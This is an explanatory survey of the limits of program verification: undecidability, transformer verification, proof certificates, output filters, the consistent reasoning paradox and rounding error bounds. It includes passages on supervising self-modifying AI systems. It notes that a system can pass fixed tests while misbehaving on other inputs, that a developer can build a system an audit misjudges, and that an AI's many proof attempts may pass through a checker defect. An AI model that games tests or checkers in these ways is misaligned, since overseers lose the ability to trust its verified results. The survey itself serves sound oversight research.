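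Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This agreement in safety is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

The paper then draws two conclusions that don't follow. One is that no algorithm can predict whether the successor will be safe, even given that the current program is safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the successor keeps the current program's answer to input 0 but runs forever on all other inputs. Every safe program's successor is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The conclusion does hold for some rules, including the one about even and odd answers.

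The paper also concludes, incorrectly, that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behavior eventually stops changing. Under the rule about even and odd answers, the program that always returns 0 turns into one that always returns 2, then 4, and so on. Its behavior never stops changing, yet a line of arithmetic proves that every version is safe.

The assumptions also exclude important kinds of self-modification. The first assumption fails for ordinary training, because two neural networks can compute the same function with different parameters and then change differently when trained further. The third fails for a system that adopts a new version only after a sound checker has confirmed a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a few permitted changes, but points out that this restriction reduces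 the system's ability to improve.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system supervise the first only moves the problem. An adequate supervisor would itself have to be able to run any program, so its reliability would be just as uncertain after it changed, and so would that of a third system supervising the second. The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule like the one above, but designers don't have to build one that does. A supervisor also doesn't need to be as powerful as the system it supervises. For example, Coq's proof checker always stops, but it confirmed that millions of five-state Turing machines run forever. A chain of supervisors can therefore end in a small, fixed checker that people examine once.

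The paper's argument against weaker supervisors assumes these supervisors see only a system's outputs on a limited set of inputs, as in Agarwal's statistical barrier. The result is correct under that assumption. If the test inputs for each version are fixed in advance, a system can pass every test at every stage and still misbehave on all other inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects Melo and colleagues' appeal to finite machines, citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can confirm every true claim about all finite structures. This matters for a certificate that must hold for machines of every size, but Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a claim about one particular finite machine is still decidable.

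### Whether deployed models can run any program

A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Agarwal concedes that the language models people use don't strictly meet this definition. Most are *transformers*, networks that process text as a sequence of pieces called *tokens* and use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the sequence draw on others. A transformer writes one token at a time, and its *context window* limits how many tokens it can take into account.

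Many papers nevertheless claim that transformers are Turing-complete. For instance, *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer with the usual kind of attention can simulate counter machines, which are as powerful as Turing machines, if it can write out as many intermediate steps as it needs. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that such proofs often let the context window or the number of bits per value grow with the length of the computation. Proofs that do this describe a family of ever larger models rather than the single model of fixed size that a company deploys.

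What a fixed model can compute depends on the software around it, which decides what goes into the window when the text no longer fits. Cui and colleagues compare several arrangements:

| When the text outgrows the window | Memory available | Can one algorithm tell whether any input leads to output X? |
|---|---|---|
| The model replaces earlier text with a summary | Fixed | Yes, in principle |
| The window slides along the text, and new tokens go at the end | Proportional to the input | No, if inputs can have any length |
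| The model can call a tool that runs any program | Unlimited | No |

The entries in the last column follow from how much memory the system has. With summaries, the system has a finite but very large number of states: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000 allow 10^1,000,000 different windows. With a sliding window, each new token replaces an old one, so the text stays the same length as the input. For any single input, we can find out what happens by running the system until it stops or repeats a state. But a longer input provides more memory, so such a system can test whether a given program stops within the memory available and output X if it does. Some input therefore leads to X if and only if that program stops.

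When a model can call a tool that runs Python programs, the combined system is Turing-complete whatever the model, because the tool is Turing-complete by itself. Melo and colleagues describe a similar effect when an agent calls a language model in a loop. Each call always ends, because the software stops it after a set number of tokens, but the loop may never end. The theorems therefore apply more directly to agents with tools and external memory than to the models inside them, although a real agent's memory, like any computer's, is finite.

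### When a transformer can be verified

The question also applies to transformers without tools. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) consider transformers that read a whole sequence and accept or reject it. They ask whether one algorithm can determine, for any such transformer, whether it accepts at least one sequence. Checking many specifications reduces to this question. For example, checking that a network never accepts a message with a missing field means determining whether it accepts any such message.

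No algorithm can tell for every transformer whether it accepts at least one input sequence, if the transformer computes with exact numbers and sequences can be any length. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, with rules about which tiles may be next to each other in a row and which may be in neighboring rows. A solution consists of rows of one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, beginning and ending with given tiles. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. Sälzer and colleagues write the rows one after another as a sequence and build a transformer whose attention finds each tile's neighbors and checks the rules. The transformer accepts exactly the correct solutions, so an algorithm that could tell whether it accepts anything could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The result still holds if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm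 of the sequence's length.

The question becomes decidable if the length of the sequence is limited, because an algorithm can then try every sequence. It also becomes decidable with *fixed-width arithmetic*, in which every value has the same limited number of bits, as on real hardware. The transformer can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long accepted sequence must contain a stretch that can be removed without changing the result. Therefore, if the transformer accepts any sequence, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, and an algorithm can search up to that length.

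The search can take extremely long. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers in which a position may attend only to earlier positions or only to later ones. Some small transformers of this kind can count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, where N grows with the size of the transformer, and the shortest sequence that one accepts can have about that many symbols. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for the problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does every algorithm for checking whether two transformers accept the same sequences.

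The proofs construct these worst cases deliberately, so they don't show how hard it is to verify a transformer trained for a practical task. The undecidability proof by Sälzer and colleagues also uses a simplified form of attention, and they leave open whether it extends to the usual form. There is little research on verifying transformers in practice. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists only two works on verifying transformers, both about robustness, and describes general results on decidable cases as unexplored.

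### Auditing any system and proving one safe

A regulator can't guarantee that it will correctly judge the safety of every AI system it receives if those systems can run any program and take inputs of any length. A developer who knows the audit procedure can write a system that the procedure misjudges. The regulator can guarantee that it never certifies an unsafe system, but only by rejecting some safe ones. This limit matters most when developers have something to hide, or when training has produced a system that nobody designed to be checked.

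It may still be possible to prove that a particular system has a given property. In the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, one participant concluded from the theorem that an AI agent can't work out from another agent's source code how that agent makes decisions. Others pointed out that the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, so it may still be possible to do this for a particular one. A developer who wants a proof can choose a design that makes one easier to find, and can give the regulator the proof along with the system.

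The theorems can still apply to a single fixed system if it runs whatever programs it receives. An agent with a Python tool is such a system, and no algorithm can tell for every prompt whether the agent will finish its task. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about such a system are undecidable, but it may still have properties that can be proved. The seL4 microkernel also runs programs that its developers have never seen, and many questions about what those programs will do are undecidable. Yet there is a proof that the programs can't leak secrets to each other through the channels in the proof's model, and it holds whatever the programs do.

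## Obtaining a guarantee where no general checker exists

Since no verifier can classify every program correctly, anyone who needs a guarantee has to compromise. They can accept fewer programs, let the verifier return "unknown", ask the programmer for a proof, check outputs one at a time, or limit the guarantee to a certain number of execution steps. Large projects usually combine several of these.

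### Restricting the programs

Some programming languages accept only programs that stop. They allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed in advance, or let a function call itself only if each call works on a smaller piece of data. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean apply rules of this kind to functions used in proofs.

A language in which every program finishes must leave out some programs that always finish. We can list all its programs that take a whole number and return one, and define f(n) as one more than the result of the nth program on the input n. Computing f always finishes, because every program on the list does. But for every n, f differs from the nth program on the input n, so no program on the list computes f. For the same reason, the language can't express an interpreter for itself.

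In any language, the software around a program can count its steps and stop it after a set number. The generator program makes at most 150 passes on the inputs its guarantee covers, so a limit of 150 passes never stops it early on those inputs. If an operator enters a step size of zero, the program loops endlessly until the counter stops it. For most programs, though, nobody knows how high to set the limit, and a program stopped one step too early may return nothing useful.

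Even when a program is certain to stop, its other properties may be undecidable, but restricting programs to a narrower class can help with those too. *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)*, a description of a termination prover, considers loops that are *triangular*, meaning that their variables do not depend on each other in a circle. If, in addition, no variable appears non-linearly in its own update, a tool can compute a formula for the state after n passes. For example, if each pass multiplies a variable by 4, its value after n passes is its starting value times 4ⁿ. A question about the loop then becomes a question about a formula in n. Of 1,511 polynomial loops from a standard collection of termination problems, only 26 were not triangular, although that collection may not resemble ordinary software.

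### Letting the verifier answer "unknown"

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, accepts every program but does not always reach a verdict. The verifier runs the program on whole sets of values at once. When it can't describe a set exactly, it uses a larger one. Consider this program for a whole number x:

1. Set x to 0.
2. While x is below 10, add 2 to x.
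3. Compute 1/(x − 11).

A real run leaves the loop with x = 10 and computes 1/(−1). Suppose the verifier records only the lowest and highest values that x can have when the program tests the loop's condition. At first both are 0. Successive passes extend the range to 0–2, 0–4, 0–6, 0–8 and 0–10. Only values up to 9 can enter the loop again, and 9 + 2 = 11, so the range grows to 0–11 and then stays the same. The loop ends when x is at least 10, so the verifier's range for x after the loop is 10–11.

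This proves that x never exceeds 11. But a range doesn't record that x is always even, so the verifier can't exclude x = 11 and warns of a division by zero that never happens. A verifier that also tracks whether numbers are even or odd would rule out 11, but it would still raise false alarms on other programs.

The generator program causes a different one. If A's load is between 0 and 150 megawatts and the step is between 1 and 10, subtracting the step gives a range from −10 to 149, which includes negative loads. The program makes a move only when A's load is at least as large as the step, but two separate ranges can't express this condition. To prove that the load never becomes negative, the verifier has to track the difference between the load and the step.

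If the limit in the first example were a billion instead of 10, the ranges would take half a billion rounds to settle. Verifiers avoid this by *widening*, which means replacing a growing bound with infinity after a few rounds. They then use the loop's condition to lower the bound again where they can. Widening ensures that the analysis stops, but it often causes more false alarms.

The halting proof showed that every sound verifier fails to recognize some program that stops. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) point out in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that people who trust the verifier may be able to confirm that this program stops. It loops forever only if the verifier confirms that it stops, which would make the verifier's claim false. A sound verifier makes no false claims, so the program must stop. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted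 and able to solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

The human's advantage here is the extra assumption that the verifier is sound. If the human assumes this because of past tests, the proof is no more certain than those tests. One can also build a second verifier with the same assumption built in, which confirms the program but will fail on another program built from the second verifier's own text. The theorem's definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since a system fails it if there is even one problem it never solves.

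### Requiring a proof with the program

A programmer who knows why a loop finishes can supply the reason as a *ranking function*. This assigns a whole number to each state of the program. The number must be above zero whenever the loop makes another pass, and every pass must lower it. Take the loop "while x is greater than y, subtract 1 from x and add 2 to y", for whole numbers x and y. The function x − y works:

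- When x is greater than y, x − y is at least 1.
- One pass changes x − y to (x − 1) − (y + 2), which is 3 less.

The loop therefore makes at most four passes when it starts from x = 10 and y = 0. It in fact makes four, ending with x = 6 and y = 8. Checking the function takes two lines of algebra, though finding it may take ingenuity or a long search.

Proving that some loops finish requires tracking more than one number. Suppose x and y are non-negative whole numbers, and a loop runs while x is above zero. If y is above zero, the loop subtracts 1 from y. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from x and asks the user for a new y. Nobody can predict the number of passes, because the user may enter any non-negative whole number. But the pair (x, y) decreases with every pass if we compare pairs by x first, and by y only when the x values are equal. Pairs of non-negative whole numbers can't decrease forever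 in this order, so the loop finishes.

Nobody has proved that the Collatz loop finishes from every starting number. The loop halves x if it is even and replaces it with 3x + 1 if it is odd, until x reaches 1. Starting from 27, x climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 passes. If the loop always finishes, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function, but proving that this number always exists would mean solving the Collatz problem. Someone who requires a proof of termination has to reject such a program, even if it always finishes.

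The checker for such proofs can be small because it needs only the rules of proof, such as the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together give "B". It goes through a finite text and doesn't have to search for anything. Users don't have to trust the person or program that found the proof.

### How often the tools are wrong

Competitions between verification tools show how much this separation matters. According to the University of Innsbruck's *Tools of the CL-Group are Successful at International Competitions* (2025), the 2025 Termination Competition admitted formally verified checkers to examine the other tools' justifications, because those tools might have bugs. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists stricter rules for a competition between logic solvers. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" must supply a proof, and the instance counts as unsolved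 if the proof checker runs out of time.

In *termCOMP '26*, Frohn (2026) presented the July results of the next Termination Competition, which show both progress and mistakes. One tool, MnM, produced 131 new proofs for string rewriting systems, sets of rules for replacing parts of a text. A researcher had contributed 16 new systems that were supposed to run forever without repeating, but certified proofs showed that one of them stops and another repeats itself. The established tool AProVE produced a faulty termination proof for one of the 16. In the category for C programs, Frohn counts 94 errors by the tool MuVal and notes a last-minute update. Two other tools gave contradictory results for a program with whole-number variables, and the conflict was not resolved.

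The largest comparison covers ordinary software. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on a competition that ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. The tasks covered six specifications, including termination, the absence of arithmetic overflow and the correct use of memory. Each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

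| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "the specification holds" | +2 |
| Correct "the program violates it" | +1 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| False alarm | −16 |
| Wrong proof | −32 |

Under these rules, a guess has a positive expected score only if it is right more than about 94 percent of the time (32/34 for "holds", 16/17 for "violates"). Below that, answering "unknown" has a better expected score.

The competition also asks for certificates, which it calls witnesses, and runs separate programs to validate them. In 2026 the organizers cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task. But many categories, including memory safety, still have no supported format for correctness witnesses. For termination, validators check the witnesses, but the results don't affect the score. In these categories,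 the organizers can compare a "yes" with the expected answer, but a user with a new program doesn't have an expected answer.

### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed with a machine-checked proof that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, compares it with other compilers. Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong machine code for some valid program.

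CompCert's errors lay outside what its proof covered. Some were in an unverified early stage of the compiler. Another arose because the proof's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After the developers fixed the errors, about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from the development version. The other compilers failed the same test, though testing can't prove that CompCert has no such errors left.

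Proofs of this kind take a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the original proof for the seL4 kernel, which covered about 8,700 lines of C, ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the start-up code.

### Proofs and programs by AI systems

AI systems have begun to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their formal specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications for this task. The language models available then succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically. Their success rate was 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean.

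Machine-checked results such as Claude's Lean translation of a Busy Beaver proof and the security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* are easier to trust than most AI output because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

People still have to examine mainly the specification. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A precondition that no input can satisfy is worse, because every program then meets the specification.

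A defect in the checker matters more when an AI system submits thousands of attempts, since one of them may pass because of the defect, even if no one intended it. Running several independently written checkers reduces this risk, but it does not protect against a wrong specification, which all of them would use, or against hardware that behaves differently from the model.

### Checking each output

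A guarantee about outputs doesn't require knowing anything about the program that produces them. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a default known to pass. For the two generators, the filter would check that both loads are non-negative and add up to the demand. If either check fails, it would put the whole load on A, provided A can carry it. The program that splits the demand could then be a neural network that nobody has analyzed.

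Both the program and the check must always stop. If the program never returns an output, the check has nothing to examine, and if the check never finishes, the output never reaches the generators. A timer that interrupts either one and triggers the default solves this, as long as the default is available in time. For an agent that calls a model in a loop, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the model into a final state after a fixed number of iterations, so the outer loop ends as well.

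A filter that judges each output separately can miss harm that builds up over many outputs. An agent may empty an account through a thousand payments that are each below the limit, so the filter has to record the total.

The default can also be unsafe, as when a car stops on a railway crossing instead of an empty road. The filter therefore has to reject any action that would lead to a state where the default no longer works, for example by checking that the car could still stop short of the crossing. Each check takes time, and the default may be worse than the output it replaces. For optimization problems, the default is often the answer of a conventional solver.

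### Limiting the number of steps

*Bounded model checking* restricts the guarantee to runs of at most k steps. The tool translates k copies of the loop's body into logical conditions, adds the condition that an error occurs, and gives them all to a solver.

Suppose a program starts with x = 0, adds 1 or 3 on each pass depending on the input, and fails when x equals 10. For k = 3 passes, the conditions have no solution because x can reach at most 9. For k = 4, the solver finds inputs that add 3, 3, 3 and 1, which the programmer can use to reproduce the failure. The result for k = 3 was correct, but it did not rule out a failure on the fourth pass.

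The number of possible runs in this example doubles with each pass. Solvers can often rule out many runs together, but large values of k still take a lot of computation. The result is a full guarantee if the loop can't make more than k passes, as with k = 150 for the generator program on its stated inputs.

Another way to remove the limit is induction, in which the tool also proves that if the specification has held for k steps in a row, it holds at the next one. ESBMC-kind, which combines bounded model checking with such a proof, came second in the unreachable-code category at SV-COMP (2026), the competition that Beyer and Strejček describe.

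### The consistent reasoning paradox

The option of answering "unknown" also matters for question-answering systems. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues prove in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) that on some collections of simple problems, a system that always answers must be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.

In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second. The total time is shortest when the patient receives only the faster treatment. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good.

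The difficulty comes from how a question can state the rates. It can give each rate as a program that takes a number n and returns a value within 2⁻ⁿ of the rate. Many programs describe the same rate, just as "0.5" and "one half" describe the same number. Two questions are *equivalent* if their programs describe the same rates. An answer is correct if it lies within 0.1 of a true solution. A system that always answers is *consistently reasoning* if, whenever it is correct on one question, it is also correct on every equivalent one.

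A simple version of the argument shows why a system S that always answers must fail:

1. Write a question whose two programs both return 0.5 at first. When they receive n, they also run S for n steps on this same question.
2. Suppose S answers after m steps. If it gives the first treatment at least as much time as the second, the second program raises its rate to 0.5 + 2⁻ᵐ. Otherwise the first program raises its rate by that amount.
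3. The values returned earlier remain accurate enough, because 2⁻ᵐ is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ for every n below m. But the right answer is now to use only the treatment that S did not favor, so S is wrong.

Irrelevant changes to the programs' text produce infinitely many such questions.

If each problem has only one fixed wording, however, a system can answer all of them correctly. It stores an answer for the one question in which the rates are equal. For any other question, it requests increasingly precise values until the rates differ, then picks the faster treatment. Given an unfamiliar wording of the tied problem, it would compare values forever. The paradox is that no system can answer every problem correctly in all wordings, even though one can do so when each problem has a single wording.

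Bastounis and colleagues resolve this by limiting how long the system compares the rates. If it finds a difference in that time, it returns the answer with a proof. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". With enough time, it answers every question that has a single solution, but it abstains on every wording of the tied problem, even though any optimal split would be correct.

Their *"I don't know" function* equals 1 for questions the system eventually answers and 0 for those on which it always abstains. In this example, the set of questions with value 1 is semi-decidable but not decidable, because a comparison can reveal any difference between the rates but no algorithm can confirm every tie. The system therefore can't determine in advance which questions to decline, so it has to try each one and stop at some point if it has found no answer.

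No randomized checker can detect the wrong answers with a probability above one half on every input. Some correct answers also have no proof in standard set theory. For example, the programs in the question could search for a proof that some answer is correct and, if they find one, change a rate to make that answer wrong. If set theory proves nothing false about programs, they never find such a proof. The rates then stay equal and every optimal split is correct, but set theory cannot prove that any of them is.

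The error in the treatment example can be harmless. A system that reads both rates to within 2⁻³⁰ before choosing may pick the slower treatment, but with rates near 0.5 this adds less than a hundred-millionth of a second. The theorem measures error by how far the answer is from the best one, and here two very different answers give almost the same treatment time.

### How far the paradox applies to present models

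Bastounis and colleagues claim that modern chatbots will not be trustworthy until they implicitly compute an "I don't know" function. The paper shows GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude solving one treatment problem and failing on another. These failures are consistent with the theorem, but ordinary arithmetic mistakes could also explain them.

The questions on which the theorem guarantees failure contain the system's own code. If the programming language is MATLAB, they are at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's program. A large language model's context window is far too small to hold a question that contains all the model's parameters. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, but nobody can readily cut such a part out of a trained network. They also argue that a human-level system can't have a limit on input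 length, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00…01 however long the string is. This may be true of an idealized system, but deployed models have such a limit.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also concludes that current language models do not strictly belong to the class of systems in the theorem, and does not claim that they reason consistently in the theorem's sense. The usual practical method is to have a model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, but this doesn't compute the theorem's function either. It can reduce errors, but a model can still be wrong when its confidence is high.

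For current models, how tests are scored may explain more than the theorem does. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at abstaining when they should. On another group's index, which gives credit for abstaining, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as the competition for software verifiers does.

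## Bounding rounding error

With a step of 0.1 megawatts, rounding can make the generator program's two loads drift from the demand. Finding an upper limit on that drift requires knowing how the machine stores and rounds numbers.

### Floating-point numbers

Most computers store a real number in *floating-point* form, ±m × 2ᵏ. The *significand* m is a whole number with a fixed number of bits t, and the *exponent* k is a whole number from a limited range. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, t is 8, so m lies between 128 and 255 except for numbers extremely close to zero. The bfloat16 number nearest to 0.1 is 205 × 2⁻¹¹, or 0.10009765625.

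Rounding to the nearest machine number changes m by at most one half. Since m is at least 2ᵗ⁻¹, the relative error is at most 2⁻ᵗ. This limit is the *unit roundoff* u. Higham (2022), in *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions*, lists the common formats:

| Format | Bits in the significand | Unit roundoff u | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (double precision) | 53 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ |
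| 32-bit (single precision) | 24 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit (half precision, fp16) | 11 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |

The last two formats take up the same space, but bfloat16 gives up precision for a much larger range.

### The standard model

Rounding error analysis assumes that when a computer adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two floating-point numbers, it returns the exact result times (1 + d), where the absolute value of d is at most the unit roundoff u. d can differ for every operation.

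This is enough to bound the drift in the generator program. Each move rounds one subtraction and one addition, with errors of at most u times A's new load and u times B's. The loads add up to about 90 megawatts, so one move changes their sum by at most about 90u megawatts. Going from 90 and 0 to 60 and 30 in steps of 0.1 takes 300 moves, so the drift is at most about 27,000u megawatts. That is 3 microwatts in 64-bit arithmetic and 1.6 kilowatts in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16 the program fails on the first move. Machine numbers near 90 are 0.5 apart, so 90 − 0.1 rounds back to 90, and the move adds load to B without taking any from A.

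Processors that follow the IEEE 754 standard satisfy the model unless a result is too large for the format or too close to zero. In *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, Higham and Mary (2019) factorized 1,164 matrices from real applications. For 25 of them, the error exceeded the model's worst-case bound because many intermediate results had fallen below the normal range.

### A bound for sums of products

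Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network, consists of sums of the form a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. Suppose the machine adds the products from left to right. The first product is multiplied by one factor (1 + d) from its own multiplication and one from each of the n − 1 additions. Products after the second go through fewer additions. The computed sum is therefore the exact sum of slightly altered products, each equal to the original product times at most n such factors.

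We need to know how far n such factors can be from 1 when multiplied together:

1. Their product is at least (1 − u)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nu.
2. Their product is at most (1 + u)ⁿ. Since (1 + u)(1 − u) is less than 1, (1 + u)ⁿ is less than 1/(1 − u)ⁿ, which by step 1 is at most 1/(1 − nu), as long as nu is below 1.
3. Subtracting 1 from 1/(1 − nu) gives nu/(1 − nu). This is larger than the possible shortfall of nu from step 1, so it covers both directions.

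The error of the whole sum is thus at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|. The bound holds for any order of addition.

For n = 4096 in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², and the bound is 1/4095, or about 0.00024. If all the products are positive, the computed sum is within 0.025 percent of the true one.

If the machine also keeps the running sum in bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸. At n = 128 the bound reaches 1, so the error may be as large as the sum itself. At n = 256, nu equals 1 and the bound is undefined. The actual error can also be large, for example when all 4,096 products equal 1. The running sum is then exact up to 256, but 257 needs nine bits and lies halfway between the machine numbers 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties rounds it down to 256, and the same happens at every later addition, so the machine returns 256 instead of 4,096.

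### Why low precision often works anyway

Higham notes that machine-learning programs routinely add far more products in half precision than the bound covers, apparently with success. One reason is that the hardware often multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit arithmetic. If the machine first rounds the inputs to bfloat16, the bound is then about 2 × 2⁻⁸ + n × 2⁻²⁴. At n = 4096 it is 0.8 percent, nearly all of it from rounding the inputs.

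Programs also tend to add in blocks. If a program splits 4,096 products into 64 blocks of 64, sums each block and then adds the 64 results, no product goes through more than 127 roundings, so the 32-bit bound falls by a factor of about 32.

Using such a bound requires knowing how the hardware adds. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA's Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits when they sum products of 8-bit floating-point numbers. With u = 2⁻¹⁴, the bound for 4,096 products would be one third. DeepSeek's developers worked around this low precision by moving partial sums to 32-bit registers at regular intervals. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's documentation does not specify the accumulation precision for the corresponding instructions on the newer B200 and B300 chips. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning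 library, warns that some graphics processors truncate intermediate sums for speed.

### When errors cancel

The worst case requires nearly every rounding error to be as large as possible and to push the result in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, and numerical analysts have long used the rule of thumb that the total grows with the square root of n. Higham and Mary turned this rule into a theorem. If the rounding errors are independent random variables with an average of zero, then for any λ above zero, the factor nu/(1 − nu) can be replaced by about λ√n·u, and the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least about 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2).

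For n = 4096 in 32-bit arithmetic, λ = 6 gives a bound of 0.000023, about a tenth of the worst case, with a probability above 99.98 percent. This probability is a pessimistic estimate, since the bound held even with λ = 1 in all but one of 5,000 test sums with random entries between 0 and 1. In *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, Hallman (2021) calculated that with λ at about 9, such bounds remain informative up to about 810 terms in bfloat16, 52,000 in fp16 and 3.5 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic.

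Ordinary rounding is deterministic, however, so the same inputs always produce the same errors. Higham and Mary found two kinds of data for which the assumptions fail. When they added 100 million products of numbers between 0 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, after about a million terms the running sum was so large that many products no longer changed it, and the errors from then on were mostly negative. When all the products were equal, every addition produced the same error until the running sum passed the next power of two. The sum of 4,096 ones in bfloat16 has both problems.

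*Stochastic rounding* makes the assumption about the average true by design. The machine rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, so that the average error is zero. It would round 257 to 256 or 258 with equal probability, so the running sum could keep growing. The errors are still not fully independent, but later versions of the theorem require only that each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. Errors can be up to 2u, and results differ from run to run.

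### The Patriot failure

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defense system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to a rounding error.

After a first detection, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only in that area. The prediction used the time since the system had started, which the clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer used 24-bit registers, and no binary number of any length equals 0.1 exactly. GAO gives these figures:

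| Hours in operation | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, each with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. Cutting off the binary expansion of 0.1 after 23 places produces this error. The errors all had the same sign, so their total grew in proportion to the running time and reached about 0.34 seconds. With random signs, the total would probably have been around 0.0002 seconds.

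The Army had the data for a bound two weeks before the failure. Israeli measurements it received on 11 February showed that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent, the point at which the system loses its target, after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never calculated this limit because they assumed that nobody ran the system that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the failure. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the failure.

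### Sensitive problems and bad algorithms

The Patriot's computed time was wrong by less than one part in a million. Whether an error that small matters depends on the calculation that uses the value. A problem's *condition number* is the largest factor by which a small relative change in the inputs can grow in the exact result. It is the same for every algorithm that solves the problem.

Suppose a network supplies 1000.1 megawatts, the demand is 1000, and an operator wants to know the surplus. In 32-bit arithmetic, the nearest machine number to 1000.1 is about 1000.0999756. The subtraction is exact, but its result, 0.0999756, is off by 0.024 percent. The relative error grows about 10,000-fold because the leading digits cancel, leaving the digits affected by rounding. The condition number of a difference x − y, which bounds this growth, is (|x| + |y|)/|x − y|, here 20,001. No better way of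 subtracting can restore the lost digits, so the operator needs more precise inputs or a meter that measures the surplus directly. In bfloat16, both readings round to 1000 and the computed surplus is zero.

An algorithm can also cause a large error in a problem that isn't sensitive to small changes in its input. One example is computing √(x + 1) − √x for x = 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴. Changing x by a small percentage changes the exact result by only about half that percentage. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x + 1 rounds back to x, so the program returns 0. Computing the same quantity as 1/(√(x + 1) + √x) gives 1/8192, or 0.000122, correct to all the digits shown.

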